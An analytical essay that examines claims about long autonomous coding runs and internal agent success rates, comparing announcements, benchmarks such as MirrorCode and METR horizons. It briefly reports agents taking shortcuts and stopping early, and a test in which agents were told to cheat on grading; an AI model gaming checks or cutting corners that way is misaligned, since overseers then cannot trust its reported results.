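Running time is also easy to inflate, so a long run may mean that the task was large, or only that the agent was slow and nothing stopped it. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an Anthropic project in which a loop started a new Claude session whenever the last one ended, and would have continued indefinitely. Left alone, Claude would "happily spend hours running tests instead of making progress". Models also differ in when they stop. In Cursor's experiments, Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, GPT-5.2 kept working on long projects, while Claude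 Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

### What a reader would need to know

To check a claim about a long run, a reader needs several other facts:

- The starting instructions. If a person supplied a detailed design, the agent had less to work out.
- The number of agents. A week's work by a thousand agents is very different from a week's work by one.
- Human interventions, including restarts and any tests that people added along the way.
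- The cost, including earlier attempts that failed.
- The full logs, which show whether the agent copied a solution or sat idle.
- The finished code, so that other people can run it.
- A test chosen in advance. A developer who chooses the test afterwards can pick one that the program happens to pass.

Developers have disclosed much more about some of the best-known runs than about others. The last row of the table describes a run from MirrorCode, a benchmark of large programming projects.

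| Run | Agents | Human help | Cost | What outsiders can examine | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than 30 hours | Not stated | "Minimal oversight" | Not stated | Nothing | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, more than 24 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing from that run | Not stated |
| Cursor's browser, about a week | About 2,000 at peak | None during the run | "Trillions" of tokens | Code and its history | None announced |
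| Anthropic's C compiler, two weeks | 16 | A researcher kept improving the tests | Just under $20,000 | Code and its history | Existing test suites, building Linux |
| MirrorCode task, 19 days | One | None | $2,600 | Scaffold and most of the tasks | Hidden tests, all of which must pass |

### Claude Sonnet 4.5's 30 hours

Anthropic's launch post had a single sentence on the 30 hours, with no log, code or test result. *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours* (Edwards, 2025) noted that the company gave no specific details about the tasks. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), however, reported that the model had built an entire software application. Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, which summarises a report in The Verge, describes a workplace chat program of about 11,000 lines and says the model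 stopped when it had finished.

That is about 370 lines an hour. Language models can write much faster, so most of the time was probably spent planning, testing, rewriting or waiting for programs to run. People outside Anthropic would need the logs to tell how much of that time was useful, and the code to tell how well the chat program worked.

A customer quoted in Anthropic's post also mentions "30+ hours of autonomous coding", which suggests that the run was not unique. But the quotation contains no more detail than Anthropic's own sentence.

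The comparison with Claude Opus 4's seven hours is hard to interpret because there is no sign that the two models had the same task. On the same task, a better model might well finish sooner, as Anthropic's newer models did with Fermat's Last Theorem. The 30-hour claim for Sonnet 4.5 is easy to believe today because better-documented runs have lasted far longer, but outsiders still cannot check it.

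### Twenty-four hours and 2 hours 42 minutes

Two months later, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reported that in internal tests the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours, fixing test failures until it delivered "a successful result". A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. A method called compaction made the long sessions possible by shortening a session's history as it approached this limit, while keeping the most important parts.

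OpenAI's post includes a trimmed and sped-up video of the model reorganising the code of Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. OpenAI does not present the video as the 24-hour run. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* noted that OpenAI had shared no details of the long tasks.

METR evaluated the same model and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. OpenAI's figure is nine times METR's 50% estimate, but the two don't conflict, because OpenAI reported how long the agent worked, while METR measured tasks by how long they take people.

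Even if OpenAI's task would also have taken a person 24 hours, one success would be compatible with METR's result. METR's two horizons are enough to calculate the chance:

- Doublings from 30 to 162 minutes: log₂(162 / 30) ≈ 2.43
- Slope of the curve: ln 4 / 2.43 ≈ 0.57
- Doublings from 162 minutes to 24 hours: log₂(1,440 / 162) ≈ 3.15
- Predicted success on a 24-hour task: 1 / (1 + e^(0.57 × 3.15)) ≈ 14%

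A developer who tried ten unrelated tasks of this length, each with a 14% chance of success, would have about a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.86¹⁰). OpenAI does not say how many long tasks it tried or how many failed.

METR also found only modest gains on its own tasks when the model used more than 5 million tokens per attempt, although it allowed up to 32 million, the largest budget it had used until then. In a preliminary test with Codex, the model's horizon was less than an hour. METR suspects that Codex suits a different kind of work from METR's tasks, so the scaffold may be another reason why the two companies' impressions of the model differ.

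Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Fortune that the length of task a system can finish by itself is a "very good indicator" of its intelligence and generality (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). This is reasonable if length means the time a person would need to do the task, but if it means the time the agent takes, a slower agent would count as more intelligent.

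### Cursor's web browser

Chen was talking about a project Cursor announced on January 14, 2026. Lin reported in a post that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser "from scratch" and had written more than a million lines of code. Cursor published the code under the name FastRender. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote in a post viewed more than 6 million times that the browser "kind of works".

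Lin's first design let all agents choose their own work and record it in a shared file. The agents blocked each other so often that 20 of them got only as much done as two or three would, and they avoided difficult jobs. In the design that worked, planning agents divided the project into parts and each worker agent completed one small task.

Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code did not compile. The attempt ended with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 commits (saved changes) compiled cleanly. Cursor had provided no build instructions and had not identified a working version. The critic also noted that Cursor never stated in its post that the browser worked, and proposed, as a modest minimum, that the browser should compile and display a simple page.

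Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the forum Hacker News, replied that the system occasionally left the code incomplete but always recovered, and that a newer version fixed the build problems. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes following the new instructions on January 19 and getting a working browser. It displayed Google's home page and Willison's own blog legibly, with some misplaced or repeated symbols. Willison took these faults as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

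The two sides still disagreed about the earlier versions. In a Hacker News discussion that lumpa started, Willison said that the project could be built the whole time and that only the automatic builds on GitHub had failed. That is hard to reconcile with the 34 errors. A likely explanation comes from Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, which says that the agents worked much faster when they could commit code with small errors for other agents to fix. The shared code was "perhaps rarely completely clean", even though agents compiled their work all the time.

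The check covered 100 of the project's nearly 30,000 commits. At their peak, the agents made 100 commits in six minutes. But anyone who downloads the code needs one version that works, and Cursor did not point to one until people complained.

The other dispute was about the engine's use of existing components. Truell had described the engine as "from-scratch", with its own software for running JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. The Hacker News user nindalf found that the code relied on html5ever and cssparser, which come from the browser engine Servo, and on rquickjs, which gives access to an existing JavaScript engine. FastRender also used a library called Taffy for two common kinds of page layout.

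Lin agreed that the agents could have written some of these parts themselves, and started to remove them. But Lin rejected the charge that the agents had only combined existing components, because they had also written the code that applies style rules, arranges text and draws the page. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Lin, reports that one agent had added the existing JavaScript engine because other agents had not finished theirs. Another had switched JavaScript off. "From scratch" was therefore an exaggeration, though the agents had written a large part of a browser engine.

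Cursor's claim that nobody intervened is accurate for the week-long run, because people can only stop a run once it has started. But Cursor's researchers changed the instructions between runs as they saw what went wrong. For example, a later run's instructions listed forbidden components, which the original instructions hadn't. The browser project had lasted about three weeks by then. A week also understates the work involved. If only 300 of the agents had been active throughout, they would have worked for a total of nearly six years.

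Outside experts criticized the code. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, reported that Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of Servo, called it "a tangle of spaghetti" and said the design could never support a real browser engine. The consultancy Software Improvement Group scored it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm has rated. Buntz also found that the published total of more than 3 million lines includes other people's code, test files and the agents' notes.

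*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how the critic, embedding-shapes, then built a browser by directing a single Codex agent for three days. Its 20,000 lines of code display web pages without any outside Rust libraries, relying on the operating system to draw images and text. The comparison with Cursor's browser isn't entirely fair, since a person steered the agent and the aim was smaller. Still, the result suggests that most of Cursor's agents and lines of code were unnecessary for displaying a simple page.

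### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini's project, published in February 2026, is easier to judge because it produced a compiler, which either works on a given program or doesn't. Carlini had 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, write the compiler, which translates programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions.

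If all 16 agents ran throughout, the average session was short:

16 agents × 14 days × 24 hours / 2,000 sessions ≈ 2.7 hours

The two weeks of work were split across separate sessions, and no single session had to stay on task the whole time. Each one started with no memory of the others, so Carlini told the agents to leave progress notes for the next agent. To avoid duplicate work, an agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository.

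The compiler can build Linux 6.9, the core of many operating systems, for three types of processor. It also compiles the databases SQLite and Postgres and the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Other people wrote those programs and tests long before the project began, so these results are much better evidence than a screenshot of a web page.

The same tests also guided the agents. Carlini spent most of the effort collecting test suites, watching for mistakes and writing new checks to catch them. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting such changes. The headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is roughly accurate in qualifying "without Human Intervention" with "Almost".

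The agents also had help from GCC, a widely used C compiler. When they started on Linux, all 16 met the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this with a procedure that let them look for different bugs:

1. Compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting system works, the files that Claude's compiler handled are not the problem.
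3. If it fails, compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again, to narrow down the cause.

This works only if a correct compiler already exists. A company that asks agents to build something new has no such reference.

Carlini discloses the compiler's limitations. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires some code in an old 16-bit format with a limit of 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that step. GCC's tools also handled the last stages of building a program in the demonstration video. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but the fixes often broke something else.

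Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, a compiler engineer of several decades who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, so the project avoided the argument over components that Cursor faced. But Claude has almost certainly seen the code of existing C compilers in training, and nobody has measured how much that helped.

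### What one success establishes

A verified success proves that a particular model can do a task with a particular scaffold, budget and amount of human help. If earlier models failed at the same task, it is also evidence of progress. Carlini, for example, had tried the compiler project with each model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

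One success in one attempt does not show how often the model would succeed, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval assumes that the developer would have reported a failure. Demonstrations also rarely use typical tasks. Carlini, for example, deliberately chose a project at the edge of what models "can just barely achieve".

The success rate matters to a company that wants to hand a project to agents. If each attempt costs $20,000 and one in four succeeds, the average cost of a success is $80,000, plus the staff time needed to work out which attempts failed.

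The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of project. Cursor's post also describes a three-week run in which agents converted part of the company's own product from one web framework to another, adding or removing more than 450,000 lines. The result passed Cursor's automatic checks but still needed careful review. In another product, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor merged the change. This change attracted much less attention than the browser, though it is arguably better evidence of useful work.

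### Projects as repeatable tests

The best-documented long run of 2026 was on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite an entire existing program without seeing its code. Mantell and Stewart announced in June that Epoch AI and METR had released the benchmark. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that one attempt at one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human intervention.

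In this run, the agent receives the program's documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program to see what it does. It works in a simple scaffold without internet access. Epoch AI sets the tests in advance and hides about a third of them. A solution counts only if its output exactly matches the original program's on every test. Grading takes place in a separate container without the original program, so a solution cannot pass by calling it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

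In its description of the 19-day run, Epoch AI leaves out the most important fact, whether the new program passed. It may well have failed, since The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that every model failed on the most complex tasks.

A much shorter run achieved more than that would suggest. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote gotree, a set of tools for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. All three of the quantities that announcements tend to confuse are available here:

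- Run length: 14 hours
- Human working time: 2 to 17 weeks, by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 80 to 680 working hours
- Share of tasks solved: 56% for Opus 4.7 across the benchmark at launch

None of the three could be calculated from the other two. The human time is only an estimate, and its upper end is more than eight times its lower end. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they count as failures under the benchmark's strict rule, although Epoch AI describes the task as solved.

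Because its tasks stay the same, MirrorCode can also be used to measure progress. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI now uses the 15 larger programs, each in two programming languages, with three attempts at each of the 30 tasks. It stops every attempt after seven days, so a 19-day run is no longer possible there, and the scores are not comparable with the 56%.

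Contamination is a concern, since the original programs are open source and models have probably seen their code. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but does not explain most of them.

MirrorCode is also unlike most software work because the original program fully defines what the new one should do. In the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone involved in METR's work said MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of the tasks in METR's suite. Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem had a similar advantage, since a computer could check every step of the proof. The C compiler could be checked against GCC, and even Cursor's agents had published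 web standards and reference images to work from. Long unattended runs have so far worked best where a program can check the agent's work.

Other benchmarks test projects of similar size. *SWE-Journey* (2026) mentions SWE-Marathon, which covers very long programming, optimisation and research tasks. *SWE-Journey* adds simulated users with four working styles, so the agent has to handle requests that arrive during the project. This is closer to ordinary use than a week-long run with no human input.

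The main obstacle is cost. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) used four project-scale benchmarks, RepoZero, ProgramBench, NL2Repo and LoopsBench, but tested only a quarter of the tasks in each because a single pass through LoopsBench, where one solution can reach 26,800 lines, can cost $11,354. Three passes through all of LoopsBench would cost about $34,000 for one model in one scaffold, more than Carlini spent on the compiler.

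## What developers' own work records show

Records of the work that developers' employees give coding agents every day are a cheaper source of evidence than project-scale benchmarks. Agents look much less capable in these records than in time-horizon measurements. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help 46% of the time on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's November results suggest that GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a working week.

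### How OpenAI judges the tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, examines what members of its research organisation asked agents to do between January and July. This includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so many of the tasks are not research in the narrow sense. OpenAI describes its method only briefly:

1. An "agentic classifier", which is itself an AI agent, judges whether each task succeeded.
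2. OpenAI drops the tasks whose outcome is uncertain.
3. It groups the rest by the estimated time a person would need.
4. It counts how often a person intervened.
5. It leaves out any point on its success chart that represents fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Nobody measured how long these tasks take a person, whereas Kwa and colleagues had human times for most of theirs. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the September report how it chose the sessions or what counts as an intervention, so typing "continue" might count the same as correcting an agent that had misunderstood the whole task.

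Dropping uncertain outcomes could shift the results in either direction. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 sessions and fails in 40, and the classifier can't classify another 20. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The remaining tasks also have checkable results, and agents tend to do better on such tasks.

Success rates generally rose over the period, but agents still often needed steering. In the last six months of the data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

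In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible, because an intern working under direction may need help, and the definition specifies no success rate. But someone who read only the announcement could easily believe that agents could now do several days' work reliably and without help.

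### Results by length and type of work

On November 18, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), this time subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
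|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each figure came from only 50 independent sessions, the minimum in the September report, both increases would be about two and a half times their standard error. OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison, so the new figures aren't directly comparable with those in the September charts.

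The type of work matters at least as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

This difference makes the increase since March harder to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If staff delegate only coding at first, and monitoring later grows to 39% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 46% even though the agents have not improved.

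Some evidence supports such a shift. In January, agents used most of their tokens on research and infrastructure code. By August that category had grown, but OpenAI also saw notable increases in other work, especially technical help and monitoring runs. Tokens are a poor measure of the number of tasks, and the change began before March, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of the improvement came from the new mix. Staff may also have given the agents harder tasks within each category as they came to trust them, which would hide some real progress.

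The 25% counts only successes without intervention, so the other 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in. News coverage sometimes treated these tasks as failures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) states in its summary that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". The September finding suggests how large the share of assisted successes can be for four-to-eight-hour tasks. If half of the successes in March needed help, the 13% unassisted rate would correspond to a total success rate of 26%.

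An agent that needs help can still be worth having. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The choice was hypothetical, and people may value a tool differently when they have to give something up for it. OpenAI's internal help desks provide better evidence. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical support in one of the main channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the requests.

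OpenAI also publishes agents' running time, which is easy to mistake for output. In October, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. The average can exceed 24 hours because many researchers run several agents at once.

### What Google and Anthropic publish

Google has started to release similar data, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used it to estimate the length of task at which Google's agents succeed 80% of the time in real work. Naam expresses the result as a ratio. A benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours is 177 times Google's internal figure and 133 times OpenAI's, so the internal horizons are:

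- Google: 26.7 hours / 177 ≈ 9 minutes
- OpenAI: 26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 12 minutes

The two figures are similar, which is some evidence that OpenAI's low result is not peculiar to one company's records. But the companies may define tasks and success differently, so the three-minute gap doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are better.

*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported on September 17 that the company's figure for August was 26%, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

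Anthropic's 26% is a share of all research and development work, including work that nobody gave to Claude, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks. If a company's staff delegated half of their work and agents completed half of that, the company could report 25% on a measure like Anthropic's and 50% on one like OpenAI's. The two figures therefore can't show which company's agents are more capable.

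Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. Neither gives a success rate by task length. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* combined public benchmarks with internal data to argue that AI was already speeding up AI development. Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI's data, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November assessment.

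OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to publicly track how far AI is automating AI development. It has published more on this than its competitors, but the records are its own, and outsiders can't check how the classifier judged them.

### Naam's comparison

Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, had explained his scepticism about self-improving AI in September in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). In November, Naam argued that forecasters rely on benchmarks whose tasks are much tidier than the work inside AI companies.

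The comparison uses the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. METR had not measured this horizon for the newest models, so Naam estimated it from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. Past models have both ECI scores and METR horizons, so Naam could use them to convert a new model's score into an expected horizon.

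| Benchmark-based figure | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon expected from ECI, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Horizon expected from ECI, for the frontier on September 1 | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

*AI 2027* is a forecast from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress. Its ratios test that forecast rather than METR's measurements. The 133 and 177 are also less useful than the first row, because part of the difference comes from comparing the best models available with whatever models staff were using. The first row removes that mismatch as far as possible, so 33 is the fairest of Naam's figures for OpenAI.

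Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. If growth stayed that slow, the gap would keep widening, and the error in a forecast of when agents could do a month's work would grow each year.

### How fragile the 80% figure is

The two length bands in OpenAI's November results allow a rough check with the same logistic curve METR uses. The geometric midpoint is about 2.83 hours for the shorter band and about 5.66 hours for the longer one.

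- Slope in October: ln(0.46 / 0.54) − ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 0.459
- 50% horizon: 2.83 / 2^(0.160 / 0.459) ≈ 2.2 hours
- 80% horizon: 2.2 / 2^(1.386 / 0.459) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. But it is far below the two-hour lower limit of the shorter band, so the estimate depends heavily on the slope. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents would have done slightly worse. The 50% horizon would barely change. Results for shorter tasks would make the 80% estimate much more reliable.

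The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. From March to October, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Naam's conclusion that progress inside OpenAI is very slow therefore depends on using the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon grew at roughly the pace METR found on its January suite, where the doubling time since 2023 is 4.3 months, although changes in delegation could explain that growth.

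A 40-hour working week is about 18 times as long as OpenAI's internal 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, and the gap is also large at the other threshold.

### What could explain the gap

In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections from critics: that ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the tasks staff delegate are impossible.

The first objection has some merit, because converting an index into hours adds a second source of error to already imprecise horizons. But the result is not obviously too high. If the ratios of 33 and 41 refer to internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes, the expected benchmark horizons are 6 to 7 hours. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to ten times shorter than its 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should have an 80% horizon of about 4 to 10 hours. Even without extrapolation,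 METR's fitted 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, was about 70 minutes, or six times the figure for OpenAI's staff.

A lead for Anthropic would matter more for the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the frontier as a whole. It can't explain much of the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's internal results with matching models. Anthropic hasn't published its own success rates, so we don't know whether its staff get better results from Claude.

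Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. An employee might ask an agent to fix a fault in a machine it cannot access, or give so little information that nobody could know what they wanted. If a fifth of all tasks are like this, even a perfect agent would score only 80%. OpenAI's October success rates on the remaining tasks would then be 57.5% and 43.75% (the overall rates divided by 0.8), and the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 16. The ratio would fall from 33 to about 12. Some correction is necessary because METR repairs or removes such tasks, but nobody has published the true share.

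Interventions can distort the rate in a similar way. A researcher may correct an agent's mistake after five minutes when the agent might have noticed it itself after ten. The session then no longer counts as an unassisted success. METR's agents work alone from self-contained instructions, so some interventions at OpenAI may only supply a fact that METR would have included from the start.

By contrast, the way staff choose which tasks to delegate probably raises the success rate. They are unlikely to give an agent work they know it can't do, and high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of the tokens OpenAI's agents produce. The success rate on a random sample of a researcher's whole job would probably be lower than 46%, which would make the gap with METR's horizons even larger.

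The most important uncertainty may be whose time the estimates describe. METR's hours are those of a skilled newcomer, who in its own comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take. If its classifier has an experienced OpenAI researcher in mind, the internal horizons need to be multiplied by something like METR's 5 to 18 before anyone compares them:

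| | Internal horizon | Converted to a newcomer's time | Benchmark horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 2.2 hours | 11 to 40 hours | About 40 hours |
| 80% success | 12 minutes | 1 to 3.6 hours | 6 to 7 hours |

At 50%, this one difference could account for the whole gap. At 80%, it would leave a factor of roughly two to seven, and impossible tasks might explain most of that. But METR's range comes from a small set of problems in its own repositories, and OpenAI's classifier may already have based its estimates on a newcomer. In that case, the conversion would be wrong and the original gap would remain.

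The classifier's errors add to the problem. If it often misjudges human times, each band contains many tasks that are really shorter or longer, so success appears to fall more slowly with task length than it does, and the estimated 80% horizon is too short. Mistakes about whether the agent succeeded also make high measured success rates harder to reach. If the classifier misjudges one in ten successes and one in ten failures, an agent must succeed on 87.5% of tasks to be measured at 80%.

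Naam is therefore right that nobody should read METR's hours as the length of assignment an employee can safely hand to an agent. The factor of 33 is much less reliable because it mixes the difference between tidy and messy work with differences in how the two sides count hours and successes. Forecasters can't use it to correct METR's chart.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would give the same tasks to both people and agents, and count hours and successes in the same way for both. OpenAI or Google could build one from its own records:

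1. Choose tasks at random from those that staff delegate, before anyone knows how the agent did, along with some that staff kept for themselves.
2. Save the code, files and instructions as they were when the work began.
3. Have several people attempt each task, some who know the project and some who don't, and record their times and failures.
4. Run older and newer models on the saved tasks without human help.
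5. Have people judge all the results without knowing who or what produced them.

The human failures would show which tasks are impossible or badly described. Comparing the two groups of people would show how to convert an insider's hours into a newcomer's. Because the tasks stay the same, a change in what staff delegate could no longer be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Letting both people and agents ask a fixed number of questions would also show how much of the need for intervention comes from vague requests.

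Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI have done part of this with fixed tasks and human graders, but 11 tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon, and their scores are not success rates.

A much easier first step would be to run OpenAI's classifier on METR's tasks, for which many human completion times already exist. If the classifier estimated one hour for work that took METR's contractors eight, the two scales would differ by a factor of eight even before accounting for messy work. People could also review a random sample of the classifier's outputs and publish how often they disagreed with them.

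The full test would be expensive because staff would have to repeat work that agents had already done. The tasks would also contain confidential code, but an outside evaluator with access to the company could run the test, as METR's staff have done with other data at Anthropic. The published result could omit the code and include only the measured human times and the number of attempts and successes in each task-length band.
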